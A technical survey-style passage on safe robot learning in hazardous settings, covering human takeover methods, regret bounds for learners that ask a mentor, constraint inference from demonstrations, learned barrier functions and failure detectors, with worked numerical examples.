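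HG-DAgger in effect gives the learner's own actions a weight of 0. Sirius weights both those actions and the expert's corrections. RLIF and HIL-SERL use reinforcement learning. RLIF gives a negative reward to the states just before a takeover. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes HIL-SERL as storing corrections both with the original demonstrations and with the learner's own experience.

| Method | The learner's own actions | The expert's corrections |
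|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Left out | Copied |
| Sirius | Copied, with weights | Copied, with weights |
| RLIF | Penalised just before a takeover | Used as experience |
| HIL-SERL | Used as experience | Used as experience and as demonstrations |
| Q-OIL | Used as experience | Given a bonus and lightly copied |

The last method comes from *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), which first studied how people intervene by having eight participants supervise a simulated robot on three handling tasks. People tended to take over when the robot had stalled or was losing ground over the preceding steps. Many methods assume that people take over when the robot's current action is bad, but the estimated quality of that action was nearly the same whether or not they took over.

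Waiting for the robot to hesitate is a worrying habit in hazardous work, because a supervisor may miss a robot that is moving quickly and smoothly towards the wrong duct. The participants could wait because a failure in the simulator did no harm. They might intervene sooner with a patient, but that would need to be tested.

The corrections were also worse than ordinary human demonstrations. Some followed a different strategy from the learner's, such as grasping an object from the other side. Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as a hint about where to explore. It trains two estimates of future reward:

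Q_task(x, u) = r + γQ_task(x′, u′)

Q_hint(x, u) = r + b + γQ_task(x′, u′)

Here r is the reward for the task, x′ and u′ are the next state and action, γ slightly discounts later rewards, and b is a bonus that applies only when the expert is in control. The learner chooses actions using Q_hint.

The second estimate removes a dangerous incentive to provoke takeovers. Suppose finishing the task earns 1, b = 0.5, γ = 0.99, and a mistake leads to a ten-step correction. With a single estimate, the bonuses from the correction would give the mistake a value of about 4.7, more than the learner would get for finishing the task. With two estimates, the mistake itself earns no bonus.

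On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10% to 50% higher than the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. It also improved a pretrained vision-language-action model that controlled two arms. After training with Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never completed the task. The robot poured coffee beans from a test tube successfully in seven of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the best competing method.

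*BEE* (2026) uses the fact that people correct some parts of a movement more consistently than others. If operators always lower the gripper by the same amount but shift it sideways by varying amounts, the policy has to stay close to the human correction in height but has more freedom sideways. BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods, and needed the least human intervention on all its real-world tasks.

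These are strong results for robots that can drop a bottle or spill beans. But reinforcement learning improves a policy by trying actions that no expert has shown, so where failure is not acceptable, this training should be done on a substitute. *UniIntervene++* trains a software agent to decide when to take over, what correction to make and when to hand back control, with a person only as a safety backup. That person has even less to do, as the Tempe operator did when they stopped watching.

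### Taking over too late or too readily

A late takeover can mislabel the data even if the expert prevents any harm. Suppose the learner makes a mistake two seconds before the expert steps in, and the software marks only the last second as bad. At ten actions a second, it discards the last ten actions, which only followed from the mistake, and keeps the mistake itself as an approved example. Late takeovers also distort HG-DAgger's doubt threshold. If doubt rises as the car gets into trouble, the values recorded when an expert always waits too long will be high, and the software will treat too many states as safe.

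Experts who take over too readily cause less serious problems. They interrupt the learner before it has drifted far, so the recordings contain few real recoveries and begin to resemble ordinary demonstrations. A method that penalises the learner's actions in the seconds before a takeover will also discourage actions that weren't wrong, only different from the expert's.

Near a patient or a live conductor, the expert should still take over early, because the team can correct a bad label afterwards. After each takeover, the expert can watch the recording, mark where the mistake began and note whether the reason was danger, lack of progress or a preference for another approach. The team should use only the takeovers attributed to danger when setting a safety threshold. If early takeovers leave too few recorded recoveries, the team can record more on a substitute for the patient or conductor,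 where the expert can safely wait longer before taking over.

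## Guarantees for a learner that asks for help

The switching rules in the previous section worked in particular tests, but none had a proven limit on the chance of serious harm while the learner is still learning. Such a limit is possible in theory if a safe expert answers the learner's questions and situations that look alike are about equally dangerous. Under these conditions, the learner can improve without trying actions that might be disastrous.

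### Why ordinary guarantees tolerate disasters

Guarantees for learning systems usually concern regret, the gap between the reward a learner collects and what a good reference policy would have collected. Typically, regret over T steps is guaranteed to grow like √T, so the average gap per step shrinks towards zero. Over 10,000 steps, a regret of 100 still allows 100 complete failures. That many failures may be acceptable for a program that recommends films, but not for one that performs surgery.

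Such guarantees assume that the learner can recover from every mistake. Some assume that the system is reset after each run, and others assume that the learner can get from any state to any other. A third kind compares the learner with the best anyone could do from its current state, so a learner that has wrecked its car gets a perfect score from then on because no one could do better from there.

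Without such an assumption, and without help, the task is hopeless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One untried action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance, so the learner can only guess. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a broader result about learners that explore enough to eventually become optimal in any computable environment. Unless near-perfect rewards can last forever, such a learner will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or permanently lose the ability to reach its own destruction, which the paper treats as incapacitation.

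### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced the usual sum of rewards with a product. The payoff μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, at step t if none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T steps is then

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks build up, as they do with repeated demonstrations. With a payoff of 0.999 at every step, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 37%, yet the average loss is 0.001 per step, which would count as excellent under an ordinary regret guarantee.

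At any step the learner can ask a mentor, an expert who shows the action they would take. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks to approach zero as the planned length of the deployment, T, grows. A learner with a longer deployment therefore has to be more careful from the first step.

The learner never observes the payoffs, because people see whether an accident happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some reason to believe that an answer applies elsewhere. The assumption, called local generalisation, is that for any two states x and x′,

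|μₜ(x, mentor's action in x) − μₜ(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Copying the mentor's answer from a similar state does little harm, and the constant L bounds how fast that harm can grow with the distance between the two states.

### Why a few questions may not be enough

Even with this assumption, asking for help does not always work. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of steps on which the learner asks falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that in the worst case, the learner is almost sure to cause a catastrophe that the mentor could have avoided with certainty.

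The proof divides the range of states, from 0 to 1, into many equal sections. Each section has its own correct action, unrelated to the correct actions in neighboring sections. The wrong action does no harm at a section's edges and the most harm in the middle, where the harm equals L/2 divided by the number of sections.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, the learner asks 1,000 questions, and L = 1. The learner asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, and it is wrong on about half the steps there, or about 450,000. The average wrong action carries a risk of only 1 in 40,000, but that many wrong actions reduce the chance of survival to e^(−11.25), about 1 in 77,000.

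The positive result excludes mentors whose behaviour is this patchwork. The learner has to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple in one of two senses. With two possible actions, the VC dimension is the largest number of states for which the class can produce every combination of actions. The class of rules "open the switch below some current, otherwise wait", with one rule for each possible current, has a VC dimension of 1, while the patchwork class has a VC dimension equal to the number of sections. A finite VC dimension is enough if the states are random enough not to concentrate in a tiny region. If an opponent may choose every state, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that counts how many mistakes the opponent can force.

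Under either condition, with n numbers describing the state, regret shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of steps with a question like T^(−1/(4n+2)).

### Acting only near earlier answers

The algorithm has two parts. The first is Hedge, a standard learning method that gives every candidate policy a weight and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It proposes an action at each step and occasionally, at random, asks the mentor a question to check its proposals. The second part compares the current state with earlier states in which the mentor chose the proposed action, and asks the mentor for help if none is close enough.

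Suppose a learner sees only the current through a switch, between 0 and 200 amperes, and must either open the switch or wait. The mentor opens it below 100 A. The learner counts a state as familiar if it is within 5 A of a matching answer, and the mentor has answered "open" at 60 A and 90 A and "wait" at 120 A.

| Reading | Proposed action | Nearest matching answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
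| 63 A | Open | 60 A | The learner opens the switch |
| 85 A | Wait | 120 A | It asks, and the mentor opens |
| 98 A | Open | 90 A | It asks, and the mentor opens |
| 102 A | Open | 98 A | The learner opens the switch, wrongly |

At 85 A the learner asks even though it has an answer from 90 A, because the mentor did something different at 90 A. The last row shows a real mistake, which the method permits, but it limits the added risk. If L is 0.001 per ampere, copying the answer from 4 A away adds at most 0.4 percentage points of risk.

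In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues show that any good default method can take the place of Hedge. The extra risk, added up over the whole deployment, is at most

L × ε × M

where ε is the familiarity distance and M limits the expected number of wrong proposals. With ε = 5 A and M = 10, this is 5%. Reducing ε to 0.5 A brings it down to 0.5%, but the learner then asks more often. No more than 40 readings can lie over 5 A apart between 0 and 200 A, so the mentor will confirm at most 40 unfamiliar proposals for each action. At 0.5 A the limit is 400.

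The number of questions grows much faster when the state has more dimensions. With a second measurement of the same range, covering the space at 5-unit spacing takes about 40² = 1,600 questions per action. With 14 measurements, such as the joint angles and speeds of a seven-joint arm, it takes about 3 × 10²².

### When an action changes what comes next

The 2024 model compares learner and mentor on the same sequence of states, so it doesn't account for the learner's actions leading to worse states than the mentor would have reached. It also doesn't reward doing the task well. The 2024 paper left open whether a learner could earn high reward with few questions when some actions are irreversible and there is only one attempt, and the 2025 paper concluded that it could.

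Its setting is a Markov decision process in which some states may be impossible to leave and nobody resets the system. The learner and the mentor start from the same state and then act separately. The proof splits the learner's regret into two parts. State-based regret measures how much less reward the mentor could get from the learner's states than from the mentor's own. Action-based regret measures how much worse the learner acts than the mentor would in the states the learner reaches. If the learner drives into a ditch at the first step and can't get out, no other later actions would do better, so nearly all the regret is state-based.

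Plaut and colleagues limit the state-based part by applying local generalisation to the system's responses. Copying an answer from a nearby state can change the probability of any outcome by at most L times the distance. Suppose these changes add up to 0.5% over 10,000 steps, and each step yields at most one unit of reward. The learner's run then has at most a 0.5% chance of departing from the mentor's, so the learner loses at most about 50 units on average, or 0.005 per step.

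Both the average regret and the share of steps with a question shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)). If we ignore constants and logarithms, a learner whose state is a single number needs 10⁸ steps to bring its question rate down to 1%. A learner whose state has 14 numbers needs 10⁶⁰ steps, and in a deployment of a million steps it would still ask on 63% of them. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the learner recorded data at the start, since it otherwise has to get all its knowledge by asking questions. Ordinary demonstrations could supply many of those answers, though only for the states that demonstrators visit.

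### Demonstrations in place of exploration

An older approach has no mentor on call. Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, were working on an autonomous helicopter, for which the leading algorithms of the time would have deliberately sought out unfamiliar manoeuvres. They had already lost a helicopter this way under manual control. A pilot exploring its limits moved the sticks through their extreme ranges, and the rotor head came apart in mid-air. Their alternative has four steps:

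1. Record a teacher doing the task.
2. Use all the data so far to build a model of how the system responds.
3. Compute the best policy for that model and run it on the real system.
4. Stop if it does about as well as the teacher. Otherwise add the new data and return to step 2.

The learner never explores on purpose, because every policy it runs is its best attempt at the task. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds. With enough demonstrations, the model predicts the teacher's performance accurately. If a new policy does at least as well as the teacher in the model but worse in reality, it must have visited states where the model is wrong. Recording those states improves the model, and this can happen only a limited number of times.

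For a toy system with ten states, two actions, ten steps and a maximum reward of 1 per step, the proof requires about 17 trillion demonstrations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a total reward within one unit of the teacher's. Far fewer may be enough in practice. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) notes that the demonstrations required grow as 1/ε³ and the interactions with the system as 1/ε⁵, where ε is the acceptable error. Halving the error therefore takes 8 times as many demonstrations and 32 times as many interactions.

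A more serious objection for hazardous work is that every failed policy fails on the real system. The proof limits the number of rounds but not how badly a policy can fail in any one of them. Abbeel and Ng report that none of their dozens of computed policies jerked the helicopter about as the pilot had, which is encouraging, but this is evidence about one helicopter. A team could run step 3 on a substitute, but the model would then describe the substitute rather than the real system.

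### Learners that assume the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses harms that nobody has written down as a failure set. Its learner keeps a collection of possible models of the world, each with a probability. The learner selects the most probable models until their total probability reaches β, say 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case value across them. It defers to a mentor when the mentor might plausibly do much better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

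The safety proof imagines a twin of the true model for each possible event. The twin agrees with reality until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as the event has never occurred, no evidence can tell the two apart, so a sufficiently pessimistic learner keeps taking the twin seriously and avoids the event. The probability that the learner never causes the event for the first time is at least

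1 − (1 − β)/(cw)

where w is the learner's initial belief in the true model and c is the twin's initial weight relative to it. If both are 0.01, then β = 0.95 guarantees nothing, and a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.999999. A long period of mentor-led actions beforehand raises w. With w close to 1, β = 0.9999 would be enough.

Cohen and Hutter also proved that the learner eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking falls to zero. They give no limit on how long this takes, and the calculations are intractable except for very simple collections of models.

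Cohen, Hutter and Nanda apply the same caution to copying in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). Their learner keeps several models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it. Suppose one model predicts "open" with probability 0.7 and "wait" with 0.3, and another gives 0.5 to each. The learner opens with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.3, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. An action gets probability zero if any leading model assigns it zero.

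They proved that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator always in control, its probability under the learner is also limited, even if the system never resets. In a toy example, the learner chose restaurants for fussy clients who would leave for good if the choices stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 questions and lost no clients. However, more than half of those steps required no choice, and the demonstrator was known to be one of about half a million candidates, whereas no one can list the candidates for a demonstrator such as a surgeon.

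### A mentor who is available, fast and safe

In all the mentor-based models, the environment pauses while the learner asks for help, so the proofs do not cover the human reaction times discussed earlier. A team can partly allow for the delay by making the learner ask early enough that the state will still be recoverable when the answer arrives.

Regret also measures the learner only against its mentor, so a learner that does as badly as a dangerous mentor has a regret of zero. Plaut and colleagues argue that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe. They also assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy, but two surgeons may answer the same question differently.

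The learner could try to correct a fallible mentor. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) guarantees regret that grows roughly like √T for a learner that adjusts experts' answers before acting on them. But its analysis assumes bounded losses and controls their average, so it doesn't protect against a single correction that causes irreparable harm.

Asking for help has one advantage over the takeovers in the previous section. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions by accident when in control. A surgeon who is asked for the next movement only has to operate well and doesn't have to spot someone else's mistake in time.

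If nobody can answer, the learner may still be able to do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that can either run an existing policy, with possibly unlimited losses, or abstain, which loses nothing. They prove that always running the policy at the first step can make the expected regret infinite. If every situation is far from the familiar ones, no method can guarantee that average regret shrinks, because the learner learns nothing by abstaining and trying the policy is too dangerous. Their algorithm tries the policy only within a trusted region around familiar situations. These results assume that abstaining is safe, which is true before a switch moves but not halfway through an operation.

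### A similarity measure that tracks danger

The guarantees depend most heavily on local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone places two very different cases close together. They argue that a better description of the state would put the two cases far apart. The learner doesn't need to know that description as long as the distances it uses agree with it.

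Suppose the switch's outcome jumps from safe interruption at 100 A to failure at 101 A. L is then about 1 per ampere, and with ten wrong proposals, keeping the extra risk to 1% requires a familiarity distance of 0.001 A. No ordinary meter is that precise, and the learner might need 200,000 confirmations for each action.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a trained learner recognises unfamiliar situations. The learner had been trained in the video game CoinRun to reach a coin that was always at the far right. The researchers then moved the coin and let the learner ask for help from a second program, which had been trained on the new levels. They tried five rules for when to ask, based on how uncertain the learner was about its next action. All five improved its results, but the learner rarely asked when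 it met the coin in the middle of a level. It mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin.

Over 1,000 levels, asking at random moments worked significantly better than these rules and about as well as a detector of unusual observations that used the learner's internal description of the scene. The detector probably did no better because this description didn't include the coin. Running right had always been enough during training, so the learner didn't need to represent the coin. A rule trained directly on the new levels from the raw images did far better and asked only while the coin was present, but a team cannot train on situations it hasn't foreseen.

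*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark for comparing such rules across varied simulated environments. In this benchmark, the learner has no contact with the expert during training.

The same failure could happen in surgery. A learner trained only on normal anatomy may never have needed to tell the bile duct from the cystic duct, so a dangerous view could look familiar to it. A team should therefore base the distance on quantities from its hazard analysis as well as on the learner's own features. It should also test the measure on a substitute by changing only the detail that makes an action dangerous. The test should mainly measure how often the learner asks before it acts, because asking after a cut is too late to prevent the injury.

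## Inferring the limits from demonstrations that never cross them

A learner that asks for help still needs to know which situations are dangerous, and experts often respect limits that the engineers were never told about. If an expert keeps taking a longer route when a shorter one looks open, a limit may rule out the shorter one. Some methods use this reasoning to infer limits from recordings of safe demonstrations. Others draw a boundary around the recordings, or train a detector to flag when a rollout stops resembling them.

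### What a detour reveals

Suppose an operator can move a tool between two points by a direct path that requires 4 units of time, distance or effort, or by a detour that requires 6. In all five recordings, the operator takes the detour.

How surprising this is depends on how experts choose. The usual model makes a path's probability fall exponentially with its cost:

P(path) = e^(−β × cost) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(−β × cost) over all permitted paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The constant β measures how strictly the expert minimises cost. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and at a very large β the expert always takes the path with the lowest cost. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the same model, with rewards in place of costs.

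With β = 1 and no limit, the expert takes the detour with probability e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or about 12%. The chance of five detours in five runs is then about 1 in 42,000. If a limit bars the direct path, the expert must take the detour every time, so the probability of five detours is 1. Even if the team had put the chance of such a limit at 1 in 1,000, seeing five detours would raise that chance to about 98%.

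### Choosing among possible limits

A real task has many possible limits, so the team needs a way to compare them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider limits that forbid a state, an action or some feature of the surroundings. Their algorithm calculates how much of an unconstrained expert's expected behaviour each one would rule out. The best candidate is the one that rules out the most without ruling out any recorded path. In the example, forbidding a point on the direct path rules out 88% of the expected behaviour.

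Taken literally, this rule would forbid everything the expert didn't do, so the algorithm adds one small constraint at a time and stops when the next would barely improve the match between predicted and recorded behaviour. The chosen set may not be the best, but it always rules out at least 63% as much behaviour as the best set of the same size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version that penalises larger constraint sets instead.

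Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and estimated the walkers' cost function from earlier recordings in the empty space. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also marked three squares outside it. It missed some of the obstacle's squares, although the ones it found made walking through the rest unlikely. A looser stopping rule could have found more of the obstacle, at the risk of marking more squares outside it.

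The method also requires that no recording violates the limit. A thousand recorded gallbladder removals, for example, will probably include at least one bile-duct injury. Even one recording of an injury would stop the algorithm from learning that the duct is off limits, so someone has to remove the failures first.

### Ruling out the cheaper paths

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, make the stronger assumption that the expert takes the safe path that scores best on the task's objective. Any path that scores better and that the machine could physically follow must then be unsafe. Their software generates many such paths and looks for unsafe regions such that each generated path contains at least one unsafe point and the recorded paths contain none.

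They illustrate this with a grid of 25 squares and a U-shaped obstacle. Before any demonstration, there are about 34 million possible sets of unsafe squares. The table shows how many remain.

| Demonstrations | Using only the paths taken | Also using the cheaper paths not taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

No further demonstration can distinguish between the last three sets, because they differ in two squares and no task has a better path that passes through just one of those squares.

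Chou and colleagues proved a more general limit of this kind. The learner can be certain only about an outer shell of the unsafe region, no thicker than the distance the machine can move in one time step. A path that goes deeper also crosses the shell, so the learner cannot tell which part of the path was forbidden. Knowing the whole shell would still be enough to keep the machine out of the middle, which it cannot reach without crossing the shell. But the learner may not identify the whole shell. If the demonstrator is minimizing distance, a straight demonstration has no shorter alternative and reveals no unsafe points.

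People don't always take the path with the lowest cost. If an expert's cost may be up to a fraction δ above the minimum, the learner can infer only that paths with a cost below the expert's cost divided by (1 + δ) are unsafe. With δ = 0.1, the operator's detour at a cost of 6 rules out anything below 5.45, including the direct path at 4. With δ = 0.5, the threshold is exactly 4, and the learner can conclude nothing about the direct path. For recordings from a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated paths at less than 90% of the driver's cost as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the probability that a path was unsafe fell from 1 to 0 as its cost rose. The learned map had a larger error than in any of their other experiments.

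A grid becomes impractical for machines with many joints, so *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) describes the unsafe region with a few adjustable numbers, such as the positions of a box's edges. The paper applies this method to a seven-joint arm, a quadrotor and a pushing task.

### When the detour has another cause

All of these inferences can fail if the expert took the detour for some other reason. The table uses the first example again, with β = 1.

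| Explanation | Chance of a detour in one run | Chance of five in five |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, and the costs are right | 12% | 0.002% |
| A limit bars the direct path | 100% | 100% |
| The operator always goes that way out of habit | 100% | 100% |
| The direct path strains the wrist and really costs 7 | 73% | 21% |
| The direct path is allowed, but the operator dislikes the small clearance and adds 5 to its cost | 95% | 78% |

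Recording the same operator again cannot show whether the detour is a habit or reflects a limit, because the operator would take it every time in either case. If the team initially assigns a probability of 1% to habit and 0.1% to a limit, the probability of a limit after five detours is only 9%. Recording more operators would help if they learned the work in different places, since operators who had the same instructor may share the habit.

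The value of β matters too. With β = 0.1, an unconstrained expert would take the detour 45% of the time, and the probability of five detours in a row would be 1.8%. Following Scobee and Sastry, a team can reduce the guesswork by first recording the same people where the suspected limit does not apply. For electrical switching, that could be a practice panel with no live parts.

The learner could also try to infer the reward and the limits together, but several combinations often explain the same recordings. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that methods generally deal with this by assuming the reward is known and looking for the smallest set of constraints.

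Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, show that what the method can learn depends heavily on which costs the engineer considers possible. In one example, the cost had only two unknown numbers, but they could be negative, so the expert might have wanted a long path. That preference could explain the detours without any obstacle, so the method learned nothing. A second cost model had 20 unknown numbers, all of which penalised distance, and the method recovered the obstacle exactly. The engineer should therefore rule out implausible motives before training, even if the remaining model is complicated.

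When the demonstrator is a person, the simplest check is to ask them. The software can list the detours it predicted least well, and the operator can say whether the reason for each was a rule, a physical hazard, comfort or habit. This doesn't work for a control program, or for an old log whose operator has retired.

### A barrier around the recordings

Another approach treats everything near the recordings as safe, without guessing the expert's motives. A safety filter can then keep the machine in that region if the engineer has a control barrier function h. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) learns h from the recordings.

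The method requires the machine's equations of motion and a record of the expert's actions as well as the states. It draws a ball of radius ε around every recorded state, and the balls together form the demonstrated region. It then places artificial points in a thin layer just outside this region and labels them unsafe, although no demonstration has reached them and they may be safe. Finally, it searches for a smooth function h that is negative at these points and positive well inside the region.

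A function that is correct at the samples could still be wrong between them. The guarantee therefore depends on four conditions, where L is the most that h can change per unit of distance:

1. Every ball around a recorded state is truly safe.
2. At the artificial points, h is at most −a, and every place in the outer layer is within a/L of such a point.
3. At recorded states away from the edge, h is at least b, and the recordings leave no gap wider than b/L.
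4. At every recorded state, the expert's own action satisfies the barrier condition with some room to spare, and the recordings are dense enough for that action to work throughout the ball.

If all four conditions hold, h is a valid control barrier function, and some permitted action can always keep the machine inside the learned safe set. The fourth condition is easier to meet when the expert moves away from the edge, so recordings of recoveries also help here.

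Robey and colleagues checked the conditions on a simulated system with two coordinates, which was safe whenever both were at most 1. The main expert runs circled the origin at distances of 0.27 to 0.33, and the artificial unsafe points lay at distances of 0.1 and 0.5. With a = 0.3 and points within 0.033 of every place in the layer, L had to be below 9 there. With b = 0.1 and recorded states within 0.017, L could be at most 6 around the safe states. The learned function met all the conditions but certified only a ring around the expert's path, even though the centre was safe and the true limit was at least twice as far out as the artificial one. They also describe an extension that removes the labels in the centre, since the machine cannot leave the centre without crossing the certified ring.

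As with the mentor's answers in the previous section, coverage takes many more samples as the number of quantities in the state grows. Filling a region of width r takes roughly (r/ε)ᵈ samples, where d is the number of quantities. With r = 1 and ε = 1/60, two quantities need about 3,600 samples and six need about 47 billion. Experts visit only a small part of all possible states, which reduces the number of samples needed but also shrinks the region that the guarantee covers.

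A second experiment simulated two aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 units apart, using six quantities to describe their positions and headings. One set of demonstrations came from a control program that flew from 400 random starting points, and another from people playing a browser game. The researchers trained a neural network on each set, then tested both with the aircraft starting on a circle of radius 1, facing each other, so that they would have collided without a filter. In every test, both learned functions kept the aircraft apart. A barrier function that other researchers had derived by hand let them pass closer together, so the learned functions kept them farther apart than necessary. These results are encouraging, but Robey and colleagues report checking every condition of the theorem only for the two-coordinate system.

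Prabhakar and Billard (2021), in *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, point out that this method still requires the engineer to specify the unsafe and boundary regions. They instead learn a safety function from a mixture of successful and failed runs. Each failed run has a single label, and the algorithm compares failed runs with successful ones to infer which part of each caused the failure. In a simple simulation, it located an obstacle this way. On a hazardous system, the failed runs would have to come from a substitute system.

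### The limits that stay hidden

Safe recordings provide little evidence about places where the expert had no reason to go. In one of Scobee and Sastry's tests, the rules forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so hardly anyone would have moved that way even without the rule, and the algorithm did not find it. The same could happen with a second switchboard on the far side of the room. If an unconstrained operator would go near it in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 recordings would all avoid it even if nothing is wrong there. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 recordings.

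The methods treat such places very differently:

| Method | How it treats a place nobody visited |
|---|---|
| Scobee and Sastry | Allowed, unless forbidding it explains the recordings much better |
| Chou and colleagues | Uncertain, unless every limit that fits the recordings gives the same answer |
| Robey and colleagues | Outside the certified region, so the filter keeps the machine away |

Relying on the first alone is dangerous in hazardous work. The last is safe if its conditions hold, but it may stop the machine from doing anything new. Keeping an "uncertain" category is the most useful, because the team can take those cases to an expert.

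The recordings also cannot show how much of the expert's clearance is caution. Suppose an operator never brings a tool within 5 cm of a conductor. The true limit could be 4.9 cm, 2 cm or 0.5 cm, and the recordings could look the same. A method that assumes the expert takes the most efficient safe path will set the limit at 5 cm, because an expert who cared only about efficiency would go right up to the limit. Overestimating the limit is usually harmless, but it becomes a problem if a later task requires working at 3 cm. The team should then use an electrical calculation to decide whether the extra 2 cm is necessary.

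The opposite error is also possible. An expert may safely pass 1 cm from a duct because they move slowly and stop quickly. The first of Robey and colleagues' conditions then fails if ε is more than 1 cm. A learner that reacts later or moves faster needs more room than the expert did, so the inferred limit has to depend on speed and reaction time as well as position.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) accept that infinitely many limits may fit the same recordings. Ideally a plan would be safe under all of them, but the region where that is possible can be tiny or broken into separate pieces. Their planner gives each possible limit a probability, finds a path that is safe with a chosen probability, and updates the probabilities from what the robot senses along the way. One version tries only to minimise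 the expected number of violations. That suits a robot that can brush against a shelf, but not one near a live conductor, which should stop and ask if no path is safe under every plausible limit.

An inferred limit should add to the limits engineers have written down, never relax them. If the software infers a limit that isn't written down, someone should find out why it exists.

### Treating the learner's own behaviour as unsafe

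*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tries to learn a barrier without the expert's actions or any safety labels. It assigns its own labels, marking every state the expert visits as safe and every state the learner visits as unsafe. Many of the unsafe labels are wrong, since a learner often does nothing dangerous. During training, the learner changes its behavior to increase the barrier's value while the barrier adapts to separate the learner's states from the expert's, and the learner and barrier gradually become consistent with each other.

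GAIL is an imitation method that trains a policy directly, while MPAIL plans ahead using a model. The learners trained in a simulator with randomly placed obstacles and were tested on a small robot car, with 20 runs per method across four obstacle layouts.

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| GAIL with a learned barrier | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
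| MPAIL with a learned barrier | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The barrier clearly helped, but 20 runs without a collision are too few to show that collisions are rare. The third row also shows why a team should not judge a barrier by collisions alone, since a car that rarely makes much progress has few chances to hit something. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that the method can become too cautious if the experts demonstrate only a few of the valid ways to do a task.

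When a filter uses the learned barrier to override a trained policy, it can push the robot into unfamiliar states, where Römer and colleagues found that the robot rarely finished its task. An overly cautious barrier would probably make this worse by triggering the filter more often than necessary.

The learner also collided with obstacles throughout training, though less often as it improved. The method therefore needs no recordings of an expert failing, but the learner still has to fail in a simulator.

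### Alarms trained only on successes

A team can also use software to detect when a rollout stops resembling a successful one. The software scores each moment, giving higher scores when the robot's observations or planned actions are less familiar, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold using only successful rollouts. In the simplest version, the team records 19 successful rollouts and sets the threshold at the highest score that any of them reached. If a twentieth rollout also succeeds under the same conditions, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. Because this argument doesn't involve failed rollouts, it gives no limit on how many failures the alarm misses.

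In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use a threshold that varies during the task. They compared several scores on four simulated handling tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots when the best score was used for each test. A team that has to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat less.

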